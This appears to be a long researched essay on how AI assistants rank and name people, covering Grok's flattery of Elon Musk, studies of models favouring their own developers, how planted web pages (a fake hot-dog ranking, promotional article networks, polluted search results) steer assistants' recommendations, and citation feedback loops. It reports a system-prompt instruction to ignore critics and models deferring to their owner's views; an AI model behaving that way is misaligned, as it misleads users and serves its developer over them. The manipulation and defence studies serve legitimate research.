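In November 2025, Grok gave answers that general fame cannot explain. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users can question it publicly on his social network, X. According to The Independent, Grok answered that it would have picked Musk ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 American football draft, and that Musk would beat the boxer Mike Tyson in a fight. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, it also called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that Grok named Musk when a journalist asked for the single greatest person in history.

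Musk's fame might help explain the last answer, but it doesn't explain the answers about sport, since James and Manning surely appear far more often than Musk in writing about athletic ability.

Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or wording questions to push a model into answers its developer did not intend. This may account for some of the odder comparisons. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the questions were open-ended, and the one about the greatest person in history did not mention Musk. Many of the posts soon disappeared. xAI replied to the press with "Legacy Media Lies", and neither this reply nor Musk's explanation identified a technical cause.

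The best clue is that, according to the Verge article *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, the version of Grok on X favoured Musk over James, while the private chatbot favoured James. If both versions ran on the same model, the difference must have come from something added to it, such as the system prompt or posts from X. The article also reports that xAI had changed Grok's system prompts three days earlier. But the episode also followed the release of a new model, Grok 4.1, so the timing doesn't show that the prompts were responsible.

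In two earlier cases, xAI did confirm a cause. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) describes an instruction in Grok's system prompt in February 2025 to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company removed it and blamed an employee. In July 2025, xAI acknowledged in a statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis.

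Grok has not always favoured its owner. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok said Musk was not a good person. Musk was about as famous then as in November, so the number of mentions can't explain the change. But the questions were different, and someone could call Musk both bad and great without contradicting themselves.

### Separating fame, tone and tuning

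*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether models generally favour the companies that made them, which a few striking answers can't show. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 news stories, each damaging to one of those companies. They used 25 kinds of question, such as how a story reflected on the company and its chief executive. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was.

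A company's models might answer favourably about its scandals because those scandals are minor, or because the models answer favourably about every company. The study therefore estimated how much more favourable each company's models were about their own company's stories, after adjusting for the average effects of the story, model, question and judge. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable answers about the others.

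| Company | Favouritism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's score is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, and OpenAI's to less than 0.15. A user would struggle to notice the smaller effects in a single conversation. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on relatively few stories, so they may not carry over to other news. For all four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

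General fame can't explain this pattern either, because every developer's models discussed the same companies. Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes: deliberate design by the developer, a side effect of training (for example, on text by the company's own employees), or an unintended tendency in the model to protect its developer. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

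Telling a model who made it can also change its verdict. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models, truthfully or falsely, which company had made them. The models preferred whichever company they were told had made them, even an invented one. Because the researchers changed only this information, the training text and tuning cannot explain the reversal. The finding does not explain why Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no favouritism in Finke and Casper's test.

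The assigned identity also shifted the models' ratings of chief executives, but differences between the executives remained. Sundar Pichai of Google scored highest overall, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The paper links this order to how well known the three are. With only three people to compare, the order could equally reflect how warmly others have written about them.

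The available evidence therefore often shows that frequency of mention alone doesn't explain a model's verdict on a person, but it can rarely separate the effect of the training text's tone from that of later tuning. The confirmed Grok cases are exceptions, because xAI disclosed what had happened. Researchers could separate the two effects using open models such as OLMo, whose training text is public. They could count how often that text mentions each of several hundred people, score how favourable the mentions are, and compare the model's verdicts before and after tuning.

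## Live web search and planted reputations

When an assistant searches the web before naming people, its answer depends on both its training and the pages it chooses. Most research on how assistants choose pages concerns companies and products, so the percentages may not carry over to surgeons or physicists, but assistants use the same search tools to look up people.

### The steps of a searched answer

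The assistant may have to decide whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. One of the five, a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search, usually cited no pages. When the researchers asked it how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive, because his death was too recent to appear in its training text.

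If the assistant does search, it rewrites the question. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the searches they ran. ChatGPT turned each question into about four short queries and kept 43 per cent of the user's words. It also added brands that the user hadn't mentioned. It included brands it would have recommended without searching 67 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for other brands. Prominence can therefore affect the answer before the assistant fetches any pages. Similarly, a request for a leading cosmologist might become a search for someone the model would have named without searching.

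The search tool then returns a ranked set of pages, and the model selects a few. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44 per cent of the pages ranked first but only 3.5 per cent of those ranked 11th to 20th. At equal rank, websites that the model would have recommended from memory had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60 per cent of answers if the source came first and 43 per cent if it came last. Gemini's model did not favour earlier sources in this way.

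Finally, the model condenses what it has read into a few names. In 46 per cent of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Chen and Koudas take this as evidence that models name brands from memory. Some of the names could have come from pages that the model read but did not cite, so the share that came from memory may be lower. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. ChatGPT's model ranked products from written descriptions after being told that the brand names were random and meaningless. The same description still reached the top three in 80 per cent of answers under one name and 39 per cent under another.

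However, search can help unknown names more than famous ones. Chen and Koudas repeated the study with 55 questions about business software for architects and engineers, a market of small vendors. The table shows the results for ChatGPT.

| | Large internet providers | Small software vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the model named the tracked companies without searching | 61–72% | 2–16% |
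| Search queries containing a brand the user had not named | 28% | 3% |
| Increase in the odds of being named when a cited third-party page names the company | 4.2 times | 39.7 times |

These are associations, and vendors that other websites write about may also be better. But the pattern makes sense, because a model that learned no preference among vendors in training must rely mostly on the pages it finds.

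The wording of the request also matters. Among pages on the same website, those whose titles and paragraphs closely matched users' questions received more citations. A physiotherapist who has written about shoulder injuries in oboists could therefore be cited when someone asks about that, because few other pages would match, whereas thousands would match a request for "the best physiotherapist".

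### Which pages assistants cite

Assistants also draw on websites beyond Google's first page. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the websites consulted for AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, were missing from the ordinary top ten for the same query, and 27 per cent were missing from the top 100. These websites were only slightly less popular than those in ordinary results. About 85 per cent were among the world's million most visited, compared with 89 per cent for ordinary results.

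The kinds of sources that assistants cite vary with the question and the assistant. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,000 real queries in which Wikipedia was the most cited website. For questions about brands, *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that assistants cited Wikipedia less often than video, news media or forums. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search strongly favoured independent coverage over companies' own pages. In the home internet study, however, 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations and 17 per cent of Gemini's went to the providers' own websites. How much a person's own website influences a recommendation could therefore differ greatly between assistants.

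*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* reports that assistants cite rankings, such as "top ten" articles, more often than any other type of article, and the same ranking can supply answers to many different questions. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT was less likely to cite lists and comparisons than other pages at the same rank. Both results could be true if searches return so many rankings that they make up a large share of citations even though each one is less likely to be cited. A model can also take names from a ranking without citing it.

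There is little evidence on recommendations of people. *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, an early study, found that 50 to 58 per cent of the doctors recommended by ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard worked in academic medicine, compared with 17 per cent of American ophthalmologists. University hospitals publish detailed pages about their staff, which may explain some of the gap. Web search was probably not the main cause, because ChatGPT had the highest share and only Bing Chat was built around search.

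### Variety compared with ordinary search

In September 2026, ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reported that even the most varied of 27 AI systems trailed web search by nearly 19 per cent. The figure comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They put 200 differently worded requests to each system on each of 155 topics, including democracy, historical events and public figures. They then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped together those that meant the same thing. If p is a group's share of all claims on a topic, then

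Diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Google search, using up to 40 results per topic, scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scored 2,621. Search was therefore 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7 per cent less varied than search. ScholarPeer's article reverses the comparison but mistakenly keeps the 18.7 per cent figure.

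Retrieval closed part of the gap. Averaged over the models, answers from memory scored about 940 and answers with retrieval about 1,600. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how little text the models received, since the retrieval system used only 20 search results per topic, half as many as the search baseline, and gave the models short extracts from them. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones, so more variety isn't always better.

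Kirsten and colleagues compared one AI answer with Google's first ten results, which is closer to ordinary use than reading 40 pages on a topic or asking about it in 200 ways. By their measure, the AI systems covered 71 to 78 per cent of the main ideas on a topic, and Google covered 78 per cent. Google did better on vague or ambiguous queries.

The two forms of search differed more in how they presented disagreement. All ten Google results supported the same answer for only 16 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, while each AI system combined its sources into a single answer. Someone using an AI system to check a surgeon's reputation might therefore miss a disagreement that ten separate results would have revealed. When asked again five minutes later, the AI systems also changed their answers to 9 to 27 per cent of the questions, even with randomness set to zero where possible.

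Neither study counted recommended people. A direct test would list everyone suitable and measure what share of them ever appeared in the answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this share coverage and reports that models often give only a narrow subset of the valid answers.

### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested whether he could plant a reputation for himself. He published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him ahead of some invented journalists and real colleagues who had given permission. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist.

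Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, and Gemini copied the text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo notes that Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls the companies replying that they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

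The article was well suited to searched answers because its title nearly matched the question, it had no competition for the top rank, and the models had no other champion in memory. A visitor to the website could see that the ranking's author had placed himself first. When an assistant states the same ranking as fact, the user has to open the source to find this out, and many people don't. Chen and Chen cite a Pew study in which people clicked a link in 8 per cent of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15 per cent of those that didn't.

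When Gizmodo repeated the question later, Google's summary stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. The planted claim was gone and ChatGPT had no evidence about anyone, so it chose names by prominence, offering a hypothetical list of four of the best-known American technology journalists.

The correction seems to have been narrow. Germain had also invented several traffic officers famous for Hula-Hooping. After the BBC story came out, a Scientific American interviewer found that AI Overviews still described two of them as real. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026) reports that Google had added manipulation of AI answers to its spam policies by June 2026. Google says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam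 Crackdown*.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself champion, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He suspects that the BBC story and several blog posts strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the BBC story called it false. If so, the first planted reputation grew through its own publicity, much as the reputations of Merton's famous scientists did.

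An invented contest is easier to manipulate than a field like heart surgery, where one blog post could not make someone a leading surgeon. But Germain also found assistants relying on promotional material in real markets. Gizmodo reports that answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey came from press releases for the clinics they ranked highly.

### The trade in AI visibility

Firms now pay consultants to make them more visible in AI answers, a service often called generative engine optimisation. The advice includes adding lists of frequently asked questions to the client's own pages and seeking coverage elsewhere. *What Gets Cited* (2026), for example, recommends giving reviewers data they are missing and replacing hedged statements with claims backed by evidence.

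According to Chen and Chen's summary, Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that rewriting a page, for example by adding quotations, statistics and references, raised its visibility by up to 40 per cent, with particularly large gains for low-ranked websites. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested rewriting methods from that study on more than 1,900 queries and found most of the methods largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the material given to the model worked much better than rewriting it, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same method. The two studies used different measures, as Aggarwal and colleagues counted how many words of an answer were about a page, while Puerto and colleagues checked whether the model cited the page earlier.

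Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18 per cent more citations than pages without one, but the difference disappeared among pages on the same website. The blocks appeared to attract citations because frequently cited websites used them more often.

Some vendors publish praise for their clients on other websites. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one such operation in China. They ordered two articles promoting a fictitious company, then traced accounts linked to those that published the articles. They found 3,755 accounts on three platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to the 1,985 they analysed. The accounts often posed as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, one of the platforms, the median account had nine followers. Articles that ranked or recommended products rose from 16 per cent of the main Bilibili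 accounts' promotional articles in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kinds of questions the articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve. Pages that named a client, including genuine coverage, made up 20 per cent. One account's article appeared among the sources for a question about private hospitals. In a second set of questions, the assistants named the client in 52 per cent of answers and a leading competitor in 68 per cent.

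Tang and colleagues conclude that such articles influence AI answers, but their figures don't show how much clients gained. Some clients had independent coverage, and the study did not compare them with similar firms that hadn't paid. Clients with more articles were no more likely to be named. Assistants named clients in 59 per cent of answers when a cited page mentioned them, compared with 15 per cent otherwise, but a popular brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers anyway.

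### Separating a specialist from an impostor

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested the effect of planted text more directly. They saved real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one. Twelve models recommended the invented brand in 13 to 74 per cent of cases. In a smaller test, six open models recommended it in 2 to 27 per cent of cases when only the first page was changed, but changing a lower page had almost no effect.

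The study used a page that already ranked near the top and applied its praise for a real product to the invented brand. It therefore measures what happens after a planted page ranks well, and getting a page to rank well may be the hardest part. Models accepted the invented name most often on subjects where they had the least information, with rates of 82 per cent for restaurants and 23 per cent for phones and computers. They also made up support that was not on the planted pages, such as frequent recommendations in online communities.

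Search can also correct mistakes. A model that might invent a physicist from memory can instead find a real one on a university's staff page. The section "What changes when users ask for a different list" covers how much this helps with lists of scholars. Even with search, an assistant can have trouble telling an unknown specialist from an impostor, since each may have a single page that fits the request well and be absent from the model's memory.

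Luo and Chen tested several defences against planted brands. One filter accepted only brands the model could have named without searching. It removed 95 per cent of the invented brands, but also 62 to 79 per cent of legitimate recommendations. Another accepted only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages, and it discarded 52 to 73 per cent of legitimate recommendations. Applied to people, both filters would favour those already prominent. Placing professionally edited pages first lost no legitimate recommendations, but it only reduced the planted brands' success rate from 50 to 42 per cent. Telling the models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the planted brands' average success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

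Checking names against a register that covers a whole profession, such as a list of licensed doctors, could expose some impostors without favouring the famous. It would confirm that a doctor exists and may practise, but not that she is the best person to see.

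## From a model's answer back into citations and training data

Germain's hot-dog title spread through live search within a day. Reputations could also feed back into AI models more slowly, through training. If an assistant names certain physicists too often, users may invite them, cite them and write about them more. That writing may enter the training data of a later model, which could then name the same physicists even more often.

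This loop has four links, and it would stop if any one of them broke. Scholarly references are the best-measured case, because databases record who cites whom and researchers gain standing when others cite their papers. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each link.

| Link | Scholarly references | Personal reputations in general |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers favour the prominent | Strong for highly cited papers, mixed for gender | Mixed, and dependent on the request |
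| People act on the answers | Indirect | Very little |
| Their actions change what gets written or cited | Mixed, with studies pointing both ways | A few anecdotes |
| A later model learns from the change | Plausible, but nobody has traced it | Plausible, but nobody has traced it |

### Which papers models suggest

In *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals*, Petiška (2023) asked ChatGPT to write introductions to review articles in ten areas of environmental science, with 25 references each. The median reference had 1,184.5 citations, according to counts that ChatGPT supplied without any way to look them up. In two of the ten areas, the reported median is higher than the reported maximum. Petiška warned that AI might amplify the Matthew effect, but the study had no human comparison, and people who write review articles cite classics too. The study is now mainly of historical interest.

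Later researchers used citation counts from databases to compare models' suggested references with those that human authors had chosen. *LLMs sharpen the Matthew effect in citations* (2026), a blog post, summarises two studies by Algaba and colleagues. In the first, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 read the abstracts of 166 machine learning papers and suggested references for them. The suggestions had much higher median citation counts than the papers' own references, even after adjustment for year, venue, title length and number of authors. The second study covered about 10,000 papers and 275,000 suggested references from many fields, and found the same preference for highly cited work.

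Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models with human authors one sentence at a time. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that cited other work, 63,944 in all. For each gap, they gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading and the paper's title, venue and year, and asked each model to write a replacement sentence that cited as many real papers as the original did. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the missing sentences.

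Another model then judged how each sentence used the cited work: as support, as something to contrast with, or as background.

| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that contrast with the cited work | 19% | 11–17% |
| Citations of the authors' own or direct collaborators' work | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Average steps between citing and cited authors in a network of coauthors | 3.40 | 3.65–3.89 |
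| References that matched a real publication | 87% | 40–82% |

The models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those that human authors cited for the same purpose. The gap was widest when the sentence used the cited work as support. When human authors contrasted their work with someone else's, they tended to cite recent and less famous papers. For these sentences, the models chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older, although two of the models chose papers with slightly fewer citations than the human authors did. The models could easily leave out a little-known researcher with a new rival method.

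The citation figures cover only references that matched a real publication. Models probably cite famous papers correctly more often than obscure ones, so leaving out the failed references may exaggerate how much models favor famous work. But careful researchers would delete the same failed references, so the figures may still be a fair estimate of what would be published.

Human authors often cite their own work and their collaborators', but the study found that the models almost never cited either. This could benefit someone outside an author's circle, if the model can produce references to her work. Where human authors had contrasted their work with a paper, the models' replacement sentences used the cited work as support in 12.5 to 31.1 per cent of cases. This shift towards support was almost the same when GPT-5.1 had live web search. If researchers published such sentences, later models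 trained on them might describe the people cited more favourably.

The experiment shows what models would cite in the authors' place. It does not measure how much models have already changed the citations in published papers, because an author who uses a model can reject its suggestions.

### Evidence against a simple bias towards famous men

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production* (Herman, Kovacs and colleagues, 2025) compared the references in literature reviews GPT-4o wrote for 26 research areas with the papers in OpenAlex. GPT-4o's references were newer on average and had a higher proportion of women among their authors. The two results may be connected, since women's share of authors has risen over time in many fields. GPT-4o also invented many references, so some of the women may not have written the papers credited to them, or may not exist.

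*The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024) reports an experiment much like the one on AI scholars described under "Who is named when a model lists experts". The suggested papers were newer and less cited than the study's benchmark of 50 classics, and 42.5 to 48 per cent of them failed the study's checks, which also rejected little-cited papers. Classics are cited much more than an ordinary article's references, which explains most of the contrast with Algaba and colleagues.

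### Different models, similar choices

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that different models mostly prefer the same papers, so a skew in one model's suggestions matters more than it would if their preferences differed. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote short reviews and position pieces, citing at most ten papers from a random set of thirty, drawn from 120 real papers on one machine learning topic. The researchers hid the citation counts and replaced the authors' names and the years, so any preference had to come from the titles and abstracts.

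Each model gave 23 to 30 per cent of its citations to the twelve most cited papers, compared with the 15.6 per cent expected from random choice. A single shared pattern accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the models' preferences. Even the best combination of models kept 55 per cent of the excess concentration, so a researcher who consults several assistants gets less variety than she might expect.

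Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their pooled choices were almost indistinguishable from random ones. One expert completed 41 of the 53 tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how experts in general choose. The models may agree because they learned from their training text which of these papers researchers admire, or because they all respond to the same qualities in an abstract.

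### What has changed in published papers

*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) cites a press release from the publisher Wiley, which reported that 84 per cent of researchers used AI in 2025. But a researcher who uses AI to correct grammar may still choose every reference herself, so use alone doesn't show that people act on models' suggestions.

The largest study of the question found the opposite of what the experiments would lead us to expect. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journals review them. They looked for signs of AI in the abstracts and compared each author's references before and after the first such sign with those of similar authors who showed none. Authors who took up AI became 11.9 per cent more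 likely to cite books. The papers they cited were 0.38 years younger on average and had about 2 per cent fewer citations.

The researchers also studied visits to arXiv, a large preprint site, after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing began to open more books, newer papers and less-cited papers. This comparison doesn't require guessing who used AI to write a paper, but many visitors from Bing may have used its ordinary search.

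These results don't rule out an effect in the other direction today. The data end in June 2024, before assistants that carry out long literature searches became common, and Kusumegi and colleagues say that the results do not establish causes. Broader references also aren't necessarily better. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the researchers could not evaluate whether the citations were appropriate. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also found more references and more varied topics in papers written with AI, and warns that some additions may be only weakly related to the argument.

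Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, studied about two million articles from 2021 to 2024, comparing each article only with the same author's other work in the same field. In 2021, papers with more AI-like text cited a much wider range of fields. By 2024, this association was still positive but about a third as strong. Few researchers could have written with a language model in 2021, so the early scores for AI-like text mostly reflected writing style. The decline may therefore come from a change in what the scores measure rather than an effect of AI on references.

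Authors who use AI may also have cited differently before they started using it. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) followed 71,133 authors who published every year from 2023 to 2026. They compared authors who consistently showed fewer signs of AI than expected with those who consistently showed at least as many as expected. Before 2023, the authors with fewer signs already cited older work, which was 10.5 years old on average, compared with 9.75 years for the other group. They also drew on fewer subfields and went back to their own earlier sources more often.

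A simple comparison of AI users with other authors would therefore attribute to AI differences that existed before it. But the gap in the age of cited work roughly doubled, from 0.75 years before 2023 to 1.59 years in 2025 and 2026, mainly because the group with more signs of AI began citing newer work. AI could have caused some of that widening, as could faster publication in those authors' fields.

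### Fabricated references and who gets the credit

References to papers that don't exist are a clearer sign of AI use, because human authors rarely invent them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references don't match any database entry for ordinary reasons, such as misprints, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before language models. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

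Fabricated references often include the names of real people. When the researchers could link those names to actual authors, the authors had 68.8 per cent more publications and 58.3 per cent more citations than authors in comparable real references. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher. These figures suggest which people a model tends to name when it writes about a topic, but they exclude the many invented names that matched nobody.

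Fabricated references do little for anyone's career, so the real references in the same papers matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references were also skewed towards prominent authors, compared with references in similar papers without fabrications. They call this evidence suggestive. The comparison matched papers on field, date and number of references, but not on authors' experience. Papers with fabrications came disproportionately from authors with few or no earlier publications, who might cite famous people more often even without AI.

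The study shares several authors with the one by Kusumegi and colleagues, so the contrast between their results is striking. The results could both be right, because one study measured how often others had cited the papers and the other measured how prominent the papers' authors were. A new paper by a famous professor would count as little cited in the first study and as prominent in the second. Papers with fabricated references are also a minority, and their careless authors probably accepted more of a model's suggestions unchanged. These papers are therefore better evidence of what a model suggests than of what most of its users do.

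Existing checks catch few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent passed arXiv's moderation, and that 85.3 per cent of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published version. A growing number have their own entries in Google Scholar, which a researcher or an AI tool may take as proof that the paper exists.

### From new text to a later model

The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues showed that models learn from what people write, and a new Wikipedia page probably helps the next model learn about a physicist. Papers on open sites are also common training material. Zhao and colleagues infer from this that future models will learn today's fabrications, but they did not test whether any model has done so.

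Nobody seems to have traced a mention from a model's suggestion to a published text and then to a later model's answers. The signal would be small, because most text about a scientist still comes from other sources, and developers filter and remove duplicates from what they collect.

Alemohammad and colleagues simulated part of this process over twelve rounds. In each round, eight of the models wrote new papers, which joined the pool they could cite in the next round. By the last round, the 120 real papers made up only 8.3 per cent of the pool but received 15.6 per cent of citations. Real papers were therefore cited nearly twice as often as their share of the pool would predict, though most citations went to papers written by models. The models were not trained on the new papers, so the feedback came only through what they read.

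### A worked example

A small model shows what the loop could do if every link held. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose that prominent people hold a share x of all mentions in the written record, and that a language model trained on it names them with share

f(x) = x² ÷ (x² + (1 − x)²)

This formula squares both groups' shares and rescales them to add up to 1, which enlarges whichever share is above one half. A model that had learned the true shares would produce the same result if its developer halved its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are.

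Suppose also that 20 per cent of new text follows the model's answers, and that the next model learns only from this new text. If h is the prominent people's share in the other 80 per cent, then

Next share = 0.8 × h + 0.2 × f(x)

When x = 0.60, prominent people make up 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 0.69, of the people the model names. If the share among the other writers stays at 0.60, the next overall share is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.69, or 0.618.

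The share in later rounds depends on how other writers produce the remaining 80 per cent. If they copy the current record, h rises along with x, and the share reaches 0.72 after five rounds and 0.86 after ten, and keeps rising towards 1. If they judge for themselves and h stays at 0.60, the share settles near 0.628. The next table adds two intermediate cases, in which some of these writers judge independently and the rest copy the record.

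| Part of the other 80% that judges independently | Prominent people's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches 1 |
| A tenth | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.67 |
| All | 0.63 |

The 80 per cent who ignore the model therefore hold the share down only to the extent that they judge independently. A conference organiser who never uses an assistant but invites last year's speakers passes on any skew that an assistant introduced last year. Even a few independent judges prevent prominent people from getting all the mentions, because they add mentions that don't depend on the record.

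Independent judgement has less effect as more text follows the model. If half of new text followed the model and the other half stayed at 0.60, the share would settle at 0.75. The result also depends heavily on f. A model that reproduced the record exactly would leave the share at 0.60, and one that favoured less prominent people would lower it. If GPT-4o's suggested references include more women than the literature does, as Herman and colleagues report, the same loop could raise women's share of citations.

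Real training data also accumulate, so older text would slow all of these changes, though it would not alter where they end up.

### What theory and simulations add

Formal work from 2025 and 2026 covers different parts of the loop. None of it directly concerns personal reputations, and each result depends on its assumptions.

Rare names can disappear even if a model has no preference for famous ones, as Riis (2026) shows in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. If a name makes up a share p of all mentions and a model generates M new ones, the chance that the name never appears among them is

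(1 − p)^M

A physicist with one mention in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next thousand mentions. If she were absent and the new text replaced all of the old, a later model would never learn her name. Riis calls this drift. On average, each name's share stays the same from one round to the next, but a name that drops to zero cannot recover. If only part of the old text disappears, the name may survive in the rest.

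Riis also models what happens when people or software choose which generated text to publish. The record gradually loses its more complex structure if they publish text that merely reflects existing patterns, but some of that structure can last if they reward correctness, quality or novelty. An editor who checks whether a named expert did the work would be rewarding correctness, while one who accepts any familiar name would be repeating existing patterns. The proofs concern simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, and Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

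*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) offers a reason why f(x) might exceed x. It shows that attention, the mechanism language models use to weigh different parts of their input, can turn small differences in frequency into much larger differences in exposure. When users follow the recommendations and the system retrains on the resulting records, the least popular options can disappear first. The mathematics assumes a shopping or streaming service that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones. An assistant that names a surgeon draws on text about surgeons, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

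Simulations of recommenders let researchers vary how many people follow the advice. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, ran one using Amazon purchase records and listening records from the music service Last.fm. Simulated users either took a recommendation or chose for themselves, and the recommender regularly retrained on their choices. Greater use of recommendations often concentrated demand on popular items, but this depended on the type of recommender and on whether users were buying products or listening to music. With use held constant, the variety of each user's choices shrank over time in every case.

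The choices that users make for themselves in this simulation are not very independent, because they pick from a set in which 40 per cent of the items are popular with everyone, 40 per cent are their own past favourites and only 20 per cent are new to them. Many users therefore resemble the copying writers in the worked example more than the independent ones, which may make the loop stronger than it would be among people with other sources of information.

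*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a similar simulation in which language models write user profiles, add training data or make the recommendations. It reports that these uses of language models can amplify popularity bias and gradually produce self-reinforcing patterns of exposure. In the basic version, users accept everything recommended to them. Another setting replaces some of the recommendations with what the same users actually chose later, like the independent part of the worked example. But those choices come from a fixed historical record, so the simulated recommendations cannot influence them.

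The most pessimistic result comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system all estimate the same unknown quantity, which could be how good a surgeon is. The AI learns from everyone's opinions and reports back a combined view. People treat that view as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The group then becomes confident in a false answer if

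(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's opinion full weight. With 100 people, anything above 0.1 on both sides is enough. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the right answer.

The threshold looks almost impossible to avoid with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person's opinion tends to fall as a group grows. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and assumes that people never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their own views. A patient who learns how an operation went has evidence that did not come from the assistant, and would probably give that evidence more weight than the model allows.

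### Why the loop may stay weak

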